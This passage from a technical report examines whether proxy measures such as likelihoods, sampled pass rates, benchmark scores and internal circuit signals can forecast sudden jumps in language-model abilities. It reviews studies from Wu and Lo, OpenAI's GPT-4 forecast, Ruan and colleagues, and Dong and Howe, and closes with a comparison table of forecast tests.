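|---|---|---|---|---|
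| What is made from cacao seeds? | Easiest | 37% | 71% | 32% |
| Which structure is part of the small intestine? | Easiest | 32% | 43% | 27% |
| Did either of two people (both playing harmlessly) do wrong? | Hardest | 48% | 6% | 29% |
| How many of 35 problems can you miss and still score 80%? | Hardest | 17% | 4% | 8% |

The sorting could produce some of this pattern by itself. Suppose three models have no ability on the task. The smallest spreads its probability evenly and scores −0.56 on every question. The medium one puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others, so it scores −0.09 on the quarter of questions where that option is correct and −0.81 on the rest. The largest does the same with different random choices. If the medium model's scores determine which questions count as easy, the three models average −0.56, −0.09 and −0.63 on the easy questions and −0.56, −0.81 and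 −0.63 on the hard ones. As the models get larger, scores on the easy questions rise and then fall, while scores on the hard ones do the opposite, even though no model does better than chance.

Wu and Lo averaged over many models, which weakens this effect unless related models share similar tendencies. They also ran the analysis on three tasks without a jump, including ARC and HellaSwag, and found no such shapes. That is some evidence for a real effect, but models learn those tasks early, so there are fewer guesses to sort. A better check would be to sort the questions using half of the models and plot the trends for the other half.

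### The Slice-and-Sandwich forecast

If the trends are real, a forecaster can extend each one separately. Wu and Lo call their method Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Sort the questions by difficulty and split them into three groups, easy, medium and hard.
2. Using only models below the point where accuracy takes off, fit a fifth-degree polynomial in the logarithm of training compute to the scores on the easy group, and a second-degree one to the scores on the hard group.
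3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the average score into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models, then add a constant so that the predictions match those models' average accuracy.

Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich with an S-curve fitted directly to the smaller models' accuracy. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the climb that the S-curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. Slice-and-Sandwich also did better on the Persian questions, and on a task about analogies it somewhat overestimated the rise, while the S-curve predicted none. Wu and Lo plot these results but give no average errors, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

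The method relied on knowing where the jump was. Wu and Lo located it by eye on charts that included the large models, at about 3 × 10²² operations for MMLU, 6 × 10²² for arithmetic and 2 × 10²³ for the Persian questions. They used that point to choose which models to include in the fit and which to use for determining each question's difficulty. Someone making a real forecast would have only the flat part of the chart and wouldn't know how close the jump was.

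Wu and Lo also chose the polynomials' degrees because they already knew that scores on both groups eventually rise. A parabola fitted to scores that fall and level off must later rise, even if the models' scores do not. Higher-degree polynomials forecast poorly, and a third-degree curve for the easy group was too flat on the Persian questions.

The paper also tests the method with earlier cutoffs, at about 63% and 40% of the original compute. Most forecasts kept their shape, but the MMLU forecast with the fifth-degree curve failed at 63%. These results are fairly encouraging evidence that the method tolerates small errors in locating the jump. The paper doesn't test the method on a task that the largest models still fail, where the built-in rise would cause false alarms.

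Wu and Lo also tried a smoother score, which uses the same formula with the raw probability of the correct option instead of its share. On arithmetic and the Persian questions, this score did not worsen at any scale and was easier to extrapolate. But it was less closely related to accuracy, which made it harder to convert into an accuracy forecast. On the Persian questions, its correlation with accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.88 for the share-based score.

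So far, their method also works only for multiple-choice questions. On a word-unscrambling task, edit distance barely separated easy questions from hard ones. A text-similarity score they designed did separate them, but it was so weakly related to exact match that they couldn't convert one into the other.

Even without the method, a forecaster can apply its idea by plotting the spread of scores across questions as well as the average. If the average is flat while the spread grows, the models are changing, and the forecaster should read some of the questions whose scores are getting worse.

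### Equivalent wordings and unlisted solutions

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a problem that affects any score based on an answer's text. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model that understands the question may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and so little to "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" may score higher. They call this surface form competition because different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed total probability.

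Their correction is a version of the mutual information score described earlier, with a neutral phrase chosen for each kind of task. They applied it to OpenBookQA, a set of science questions with four options, using GPT-3 models of four sizes:

| Scoring method | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 17% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
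| Highest probability per token | 27% | 35% | 41% | 44% |
| Corrected for wording | 43% | 48% | 50% | 58% |

Someone using the first row would conclude that models do no better than chance until they reach 13 billion parameters. In the last row, every model scores well above chance, so the apparent threshold comes from the scoring method.

The correction sometimes lowers scores. On HellaSwag, the largest model scored 77% with the per-token method and 54% with the correction. On ARC-Easy, it scored 74% with the raw probability and 63% with the correction.

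Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competing wordings can change a model's choice. Unlisted wordings can hold at most 1 minus the total probability of the listed options. If that remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, no way of redistributing it could change the model's choice. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, at most 0.10 is left, and giving all of it to "puddle" would raise it only to 0.45.

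The small model in the earlier photosynthesis example fails this check. It gives the four options a total probability of 0.40, with 0.20 for "oxygen" and 0.12 for "carbon dioxide". The remaining 0.60 is far larger than the 0.08 gap between those two answers and could include a lot of probability for "CO2".

Wiegreffe and colleagues found that listing the options in the prompt and adding solved examples removes most of the competition between different wordings of an answer. With two examples, competing wordings could have changed instruction-tuned models' choices on at most 5% of questions. However, the same change made some models less accurate, including a 30-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. A higher probability on the listed options can mean only that the model has learned what form an answer should take. A forecaster should track the total probability of the options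 separately from the correct option's share of it, and check whether competing wordings could have changed the choice on each question before attributing errors to them.

On longer answers, the competing texts are whole solutions. Suppose a small model writes a correct program in the style of the reference solution 1% of the time and a correct program in another style 1% of the time, so its pass rate is 2%. For a larger model, these rates are 0.5% and 20%. Its pass rate is about ten times higher, but it is half as likely to write a correct program in the reference style.

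When a change of style affects likelihood scores, the conversion factor between likelihood and pass rate can vary from model to model. If some models already pass the task, the forecaster can check for this by plotting the factor against model size. If none do, it is better to score several reference solutions in different styles than just one. When their trends disagree, a change of style may be driving the score.

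The main argument for scoring models on a single reference solution is that its likelihood had a stable relation to the pass rate on GSM8K in the Pythia experiments. But those models were all trained in the same way, so their styles probably differed little.

### Post-training, reasoning and hidden probabilities

Most models that people use have had further training after pretraining, such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. This post-training can change likelihood scores without changing any answer. Suppose it makes a model more confident by squaring its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. On one question, the correct option is the favourite:

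| | Correct option | Wrong option 1 | Wrong option 2 | Wrong option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

On another question, the correct option starts at 0.20, behind a wrong option at 0.40, and falls to 0.13. The model's top choice is unchanged on both questions, so its accuracy is still 50%. But the average log-likelihood of the correct option has worsened from −1.26 to −1.32. If the model had been confidently right more often, the same sharpening would have improved the score.

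Such differences may partly explain why plain loss did so poorly when Patel and colleagues ranked models from several developers. Sharpening can't change top-1 accuracy, which depends only on which token has the highest probability.

A forecaster can correct for sharpening by raising each model's probabilities to a power that minimises its loss on separate questions, then rescaling them before comparing the models. This corrects a uniform change in confidence but not a change of style, which reinforcement learning can also cause by rewarding any route that reaches a correct answer.

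Post-training can also change which scoring method works best. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction for wording raised accuracy when models didn't see the answer options, but generally lowered it for models that benefited from seeing them, which were mostly instruction-tuned. They expect the correction to become less useful as instruction tuning spreads. A series that runs from small pretrained models to large instruction-tuned ones may therefore have no scoring method that suits both ends, and switching methods partway can create a jump in scores or hide one.

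When a model reasons before answering, the forecaster can sample its reasoning many times, measure the probability of the correct answer after each sample, and average the results. This estimates the pass rate with less noise than counting correct answers. The gain is small if the reasoning nearly always settles the answer, because each probability is then close to 0 or 1. The method can also miss rare successes if none of the samples contains good reasoning.

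Outsiders often can't measure likelihoods on commercial models because they see only the output text. If they instead measure likelihoods on open pretrained models and extend the curve to a commercial one, the forecast also includes the unknown effects of a different developer's data and post-training, and an error could come from any of them.

A forecaster with access to both the pretrained and finished versions of some models can estimate the effect of post-training separately. Yu and colleagues' coding measurements ranked pretrained models in almost the same order as their finished versions, which is evidence that a good proxy can remain useful after post-training. But a ranking doesn't give the finished model's score, which Kang and colleagues found also depends on the fine-tuning recipe.

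## Did the proxies foresee later jumps?

A proxy with these weaknesses could still give good forecasts. Whether past proxies foresaw later jumps depends on how strict the test is. Once researchers know where a jump happened, they can nearly always find some measurement that was rising before it.

### What a real test requires

A test gives good evidence that a proxy can foresee a jump if it meets four conditions:

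1. Every model in the fit scores below the usable threshold, preferably at zero or the guess rate.
2. The forecaster settles the proxy, the curve and the conversion to a pass rate before seeing any score from the stronger model.
3. The forecast has a stated lead, in training compute or in time.
4. A wrong forecast would have been visible. This takes a prediction narrow enough to fail, and some tasks or training runs on which the ability never arrives.

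A researcher who tries enough combinations of proxy and curve on one existing model will probably find one that fits by accident. Choosing the method beforehand guards against this.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes signals that looked good but fired too late or raised false alarms. A threshold on the training loss ranked 30 small models almost perfectly by when they acquired an ability, but it typically fired only 50 training steps before the ability appeared, too late to be a warning. In other experiments, a measurement of a network's internal activity seemed to give 34,200 steps of notice, but it then raised alarms on new runs in which the ability never appeared. Howe concluded that it had largely been detecting his own changes to the training setup.

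Studies differ in when the researchers could see the stronger models' scores. In an after-the-fact analysis, they know where the jump happened and show that another measurement was changing before it. In a holdout test, the stronger models already exist, but the researchers fit the forecast without them and then compare it with those models' scores. In an advance forecast, they record a prediction before the stronger model has finished training.

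Holdout tests vary a lot in strictness. Wu and Lo left the large models out of their fits, but they used those models' scores to decide where the fit should stop. Preregistration, which means recording the method and prediction with a date before looking at the results, rules this out. A preregistered holdout test still may not be an advance forecast, because the stronger model may have been public for years.

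### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI published the forecast that best combines a long lead with an early record. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) describes predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval that OpenAI registered before training ended, using only information it had before training began.

The proxy was the average logarithm of the pass rate. OpenAI sampled many programs per problem from smaller models, estimated each model's pass rate on each problem, and averaged the logarithms over a group of problems. It then fitted a power law, which with the sign made explicit is

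−(average of ln pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, and a and k are positive constants. For a single problem, this is the log(−log) law that Hu and colleagues derived later that year, with compute in place of parameters.

No model in the fit had more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Suppose the average logarithm is −4 (a typical pass rate of 1.8%) for a model with 1/100,000 of the target's compute and −2 (13.5%) for one with 1/1,000. The average halves with every hundredfold increase in compute, so the law predicts −0.71 for the target, or a pass rate of about 49%.

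OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart covers the 23 problems in the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 landed very close to the forecast curve. Achiam and colleagues report that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

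This is good evidence that pass rates can follow a predictable curve over a very wide range of scale. It is weaker evidence about abilities that small models seem to lack entirely, because OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, on which a jump from nothing was most likely. The report also shows the result as a chart without listing the registered numbers, so outsiders can't calculate the errors or check whether OpenAI registered other forecasts that failed.

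The average logarithm doesn't determine the benchmark score either. If a model passes one problem 1% of the time and another 90% of the time, its average pass rate is 45.5%. A model that passes both problems 9.5% of the time has the same average logarithm. To predict the share of programs that will work, a forecaster also has to predict how pass rates vary between problems.

### A trend that reversed

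Achiam and colleagues also give hindsight neglect as an example of a task that remained hard to predict. It comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model reads about a bet and its outcome, and must judge whether taking the bet was the right decision. For example, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and wins. The decision was bad, since the bet loses $89 on average, but a model that judges by the outcome will call it good.

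OpenAI's earlier models got worse at this task as they got larger, and GPT-4 then did much better. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted a further decline. This shows that a forecaster could have fitted a curve well to the earlier scores and still missed the improvement, though it isn't a failed forecast, because OpenAI doesn't report having registered one for the task. The pattern resembles the U-shaped trends that Wu and Lo later found on hard questions.

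*Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* checks predictions that its author, an outsider, published in February 2023, the month before GPT-4's release. The predictions were based on scaling laws and what was known about GPT-3. From an estimate of GPT-4's loss, the author predicted a score of about 80% on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The author calculated an error of 8.7%, but the forecast was much further off on the share of wrong answers, which it put at about 20% when the actual share was 13.6%. GPT-3 was already well above the guess rate on MMLU, so the author was forecasting continued improvement rather than a jump. The author considers ignoring algorithmic advances the biggest limitation of the approach.

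### Predicting hard tasks from standard benchmarks

Forecasters outside the large companies rarely have a long series of models built in the same way. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead pooled results from 77 public models in 21 families. They compared the models by their scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, instead of by size.

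Ruan and colleagues used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to compress the eight scores into three weighted combinations, which together captured about 97% of the variation between models. The main one is roughly an overall average, and the other two emphasise reasoning and programming. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy on a new task from these three numbers. They had enough models to see points along the whole rise in accuracy, whereas a series of five models might show only a jump.

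They tried four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted on the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and tested on the other 30.

On the arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models were already close to perfect, which made the forecast trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the standard benchmarks. The correction was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results. They describe many of the resulting forecasts as using models that performed only slightly above random. They chart those models' accuracies but don't give a typical distance from the guess rate, so it is hard to say how early the forecasts were.

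Limiting compute also doesn't guarantee that the models in the fit are weaker. Qwen1.5-4B, which scored 57% on MMLU, was in the fit, while BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and scored 31%, was in the test. On the Persian and word tasks, part of the test may therefore be interpolation between models of similar ability. As a stricter check, Ruan and colleagues also split the models by accuracy on the task itself. The three combinations beat compute and model size in seven of eight setups, which varied the task group and the kind of split.

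On all four main tasks, a curve based on training compute alone gave much larger squared errors than the benchmark scores did. Ruan and colleagues think this is because developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute. The comparison isn't even, because developers know a model's compute before training it, but the method needs the finished model's scores on the standard benchmarks. To forecast a planned model, someone would first have to predict those scores. That may be possible within one model family, where the main combination rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the tests on the four tasks used measured scores.

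Ruan and colleagues registered their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The curves still fitted the four tasks well, which suggests they weren't tuned to the original models. The forecast for GSM8K without written reasoning was somewhat off.

The forecast captured the rise only roughly on another task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the eight benchmarks may not cover the skills the task needs. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and for MATH, they had to choose a new compute limit to get enough models with scores above the floor. Under the original limit there were few or no successes to fit, which is when a forecaster most needs a proxy.

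The method is more clearly useful for predicting a model's score on an expensive test from its scores on cheap ones. On AgentBench, which tests models as agents, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 from models that scored more than 10% lower. A developer with a finished model could use such predictions to decide which expensive tests to run first.

### Dating an internal circuit

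Two preprints from July 2026, each by a single author, forecast when an induction head will form during training. An induction head is a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and later "Marta", an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalski". It depends on a simpler part, the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The previous-token head usually forms earlier, so its progress can serve as a proxy for the induction head.

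Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, measured both parts in public checkpoints of the Pythia models. In five models, the induction score passed 0.5 at about 1.24 times the training step where the previous-token score did. Dong registered a tolerance of 25% and applied the same ratio to six other models. All six forecasts fell within the tolerance, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, a model from a different series, had almost exactly the same ratio.

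The six models are not very independent of the five. Five of the six are Pythia models trained on the same text with duplicates removed, and the other is Pythia-1B. All six had also been public for years, so this is a preregistered holdout test.

The tolerance was also generous. Howe measured five Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters and found that the jump appeared at the same saved checkpoint in all of them, after about 2.1 billion tokens. A guess that every Pythia model would jump at the same time might therefore also have fallen within the tolerance. Dong reports that 200 randomly chosen heads gave forecasts with a 42.5% error, but that doesn't show whether the ratio forecasts better than a constant guess.

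The spacing of the checkpoints makes the 5% error hard to interpret. In Howe's example, the induction score was 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next saved checkpoint. Dong estimates the crossing by interpolating between checkpoints, which here puts it at about 1.5 billion tokens. If the score had reached only 0.75 at the later checkpoint, the estimate would be just 9% later, whatever happened in between. The previous-token score was 0.37 at the earlier checkpoint, so anyone waiting for it to pass 0.5 would have needed the next checkpoint, where the induction head had already formed.

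Dong's less compute-intensive version avoids this problem. It uses one attention score from step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training, when the induction score is still at its baseline. This makes it a better measure of what a forecaster could have known in advance. All six forecasts were again within 25%, with a median error of 12.8%.

Howe ran a stricter experiment on much smaller models. He trained 45 networks on an artificial language. Thirty had two layers and differed only in their random starting points. The other 15 couldn't develop induction heads because their text had no repetition or they had only one layer. In the first 30, the ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token score passed 0.10 a median of 975 steps before the jump, which is about 15% of the training time up to that point. It never passed 0.10 in the ten runs without repetition.

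Howe then set a rule that the jump would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new models to test it. The rule held in all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs in a different language, and there were no false alarms in six blocked runs. These results are fairly strong because the rule's 300-step range is much narrower than the 1,750-step spread in the first set of runs.

But the rule depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap more than twice as long. Howe replaced the fixed gap with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, which was right for all 5 runs at a new learning rate. With so few runs, the true success rate could be as low as 55%. The range is also wide. An alarm at step 5,500 puts the jump between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, which covers most of the original spread. With a familiar recipe, a developer would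 learn little more than that the jump will come about when it did last time. The rule is more useful for a new recipe, when the timing is unknown.

Howe's result may be the most useful one for forecasters, because it shows that a precursor is poor evidence on its own if it also helps with other things. Howe designed a language in which previous-token heads help with ordinary prediction even if the model can't develop induction heads. The original rule raised a false alarm on all ten runs in which induction heads were blocked. Requiring some improvement on repeated text at the same time removed the false alarms, and the combined signal came a median of 1,900 steps before the jump.

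Howe recorded his predictions in dated entries in a public repository, but acknowledges that no third party registered them. He also notes that his language-model experiments cover one ability in small models.

### From a circuit to a usable ability

An induction head is much simpler than an ability such as writing working programs, and even a simple ability can appear much later than the induction head. In Dong's measurements of the Pythia models, the ability to pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt took about five times as many training steps to appear as the induction head. The labelling ability appeared at around step 12,400 in the 160-million-parameter model and step 3,900 in the 410-million one. In the 70-million one it had not appeared by the last checkpoint, at step 143,000. That model did develop an induction head, although Howe found that its induction score later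 fell from 0.93 to 0.36.

A forecaster using the circuit would therefore have been wrong about the ability in the smallest model, despite being right about the circuit. More complicated abilities probably need many parts. Howe also points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor.

The warning time is also short in practice. In Howe's experiments, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the jump. If the same held for a large model that gained an ability after 60 days of training, developers would have less than 10 days' warning. By then, they would already have spent most of the money that a forecast from smaller models is supposed to save.

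### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 models

The table below contains no forecast from likelihood, sampling or partial credit that was published before a 2025 or 2026 model crossed a stated usable threshold. Snell and colleagues' prediction for APPS comes closest in form, but they had no larger model to check it against. The step counts on the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack came with no predicted date for completing it.

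The institute had not estimated a trend for its network simulations, so its failed prediction about its Zero Energy simulation is weak evidence about how well any proxy works. Developers may have made better forecasts in private. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions before large training runs began.

The table covers tests that compare a weaker model with a stronger one, or an earlier checkpoint with a later one. Leads are measured in training compute unless the table gives another unit.

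| Test | Proxy | Models used | Lead | Result | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiam and colleagues, HumanEval | Average log pass rate from sampling | OpenAI models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute | 1,000 times | Very close on the published group of problems; too high on the easiest group | Advance forecast |
| Snell and colleagues, APPS | Scores after fine-tuning | Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 4.6 times | Not checked | Advance forecast |
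| Howe, induction heads | Internal attention score | Two-layer models | About 15% of the time to the jump | 24 of 25 new runs inside the fixed ranges | Advance forecast on small new runs |
| Dong, induction heads | Internal attention score | Five Pythia models | 1.24 times in training steps | 6 of 6 within 25% | Preregistered holdout |
| Ruan and colleagues, four BIG-Bench tasks | Scores on standard benchmarks | 47 models, fewer for arithmetic | None before training | Better than compute alone | Holdout, then preregistered check on 20 newer models |
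| Hu and colleagues, code and two BIG-Bench tasks | Pass rate from sampling | Six models, 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters | 2.5 times | Per-question forecasts off by 0.05% to 19% | Holdout |
| Snell and colleagues, four benchmarks | Scores after fine-tuning | OpenLLaMA checkpoints, 3 billion parameters | 1.9 to 4.3 times | 4 of 4 within 0.1 nats; two intervals missed | Holdout |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, GSM8K | Scores with hints | Delphi models up to 10²⁰ operations | 1,000 times | Within 3 points | Holdout |
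| Krajewski and colleagues, multiple choice | Log-likelihood converted to accuracy | Models up to 6 × 10²¹ operations | Up to 6.7 times | Off by 6% to 7%; direct formula off by 2% | Holdout, on abilities already present |
| Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, GSM8K | Likelihood of reference solutions | Cheaper Pythia models | Up to about 100,000 times | No more accurate than compute alone | Holdout |
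| Koh and colleagues, six benchmarks | Weighted loss on worked solutions | Model with 1 billion parameters | 13 times in parameters | Off by 1.4 points | Holdout, mostly interpolation |
| MiniCPM Team, ScalingBench | Loss on worked solutions | 0.36 to 4 billion parameters | Up to 20 times in parameters | Curve matched two larger models | Holdout, using the larger models' own loss |
| Patel and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | Token-level measures on worked solutions | Checkpoints up to step 80,000 | 18 times in training steps | Off by 2.4 points; 5.5 from steps alone | Holdout, apparently using the final model's own proxy value |
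| Magnusson and colleagues, dataset ranking | Probability of the correct answer | Models of about 10 million parameters | 10,000 times | Over 80% of pairs in the right order on several benchmarks; near chance on mathematics | Holdout, ranking only |
| Wu and Lo, MMLU | Scores on easy and hard questions | Open models below the jump | Up to about 30 times | Predicted a rise that an S-curve missed | Holdout, with the cutoff chosen after seeing the jump |
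| Wei and colleagues, six BIG-Bench tasks | Loss on correct answers | LaMDA models | No forecast | Loss improved before the scores did | After the fact |
| Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, arithmetic | Edit distance | Four GPT-3 models | No forecast | Gradual improvement under a jump | After the fact |
| UK AI Security Institute, 32-step attack | Steps completed | Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 | About two months, with no forecast | Half the steps done before the first full run | After the fact |
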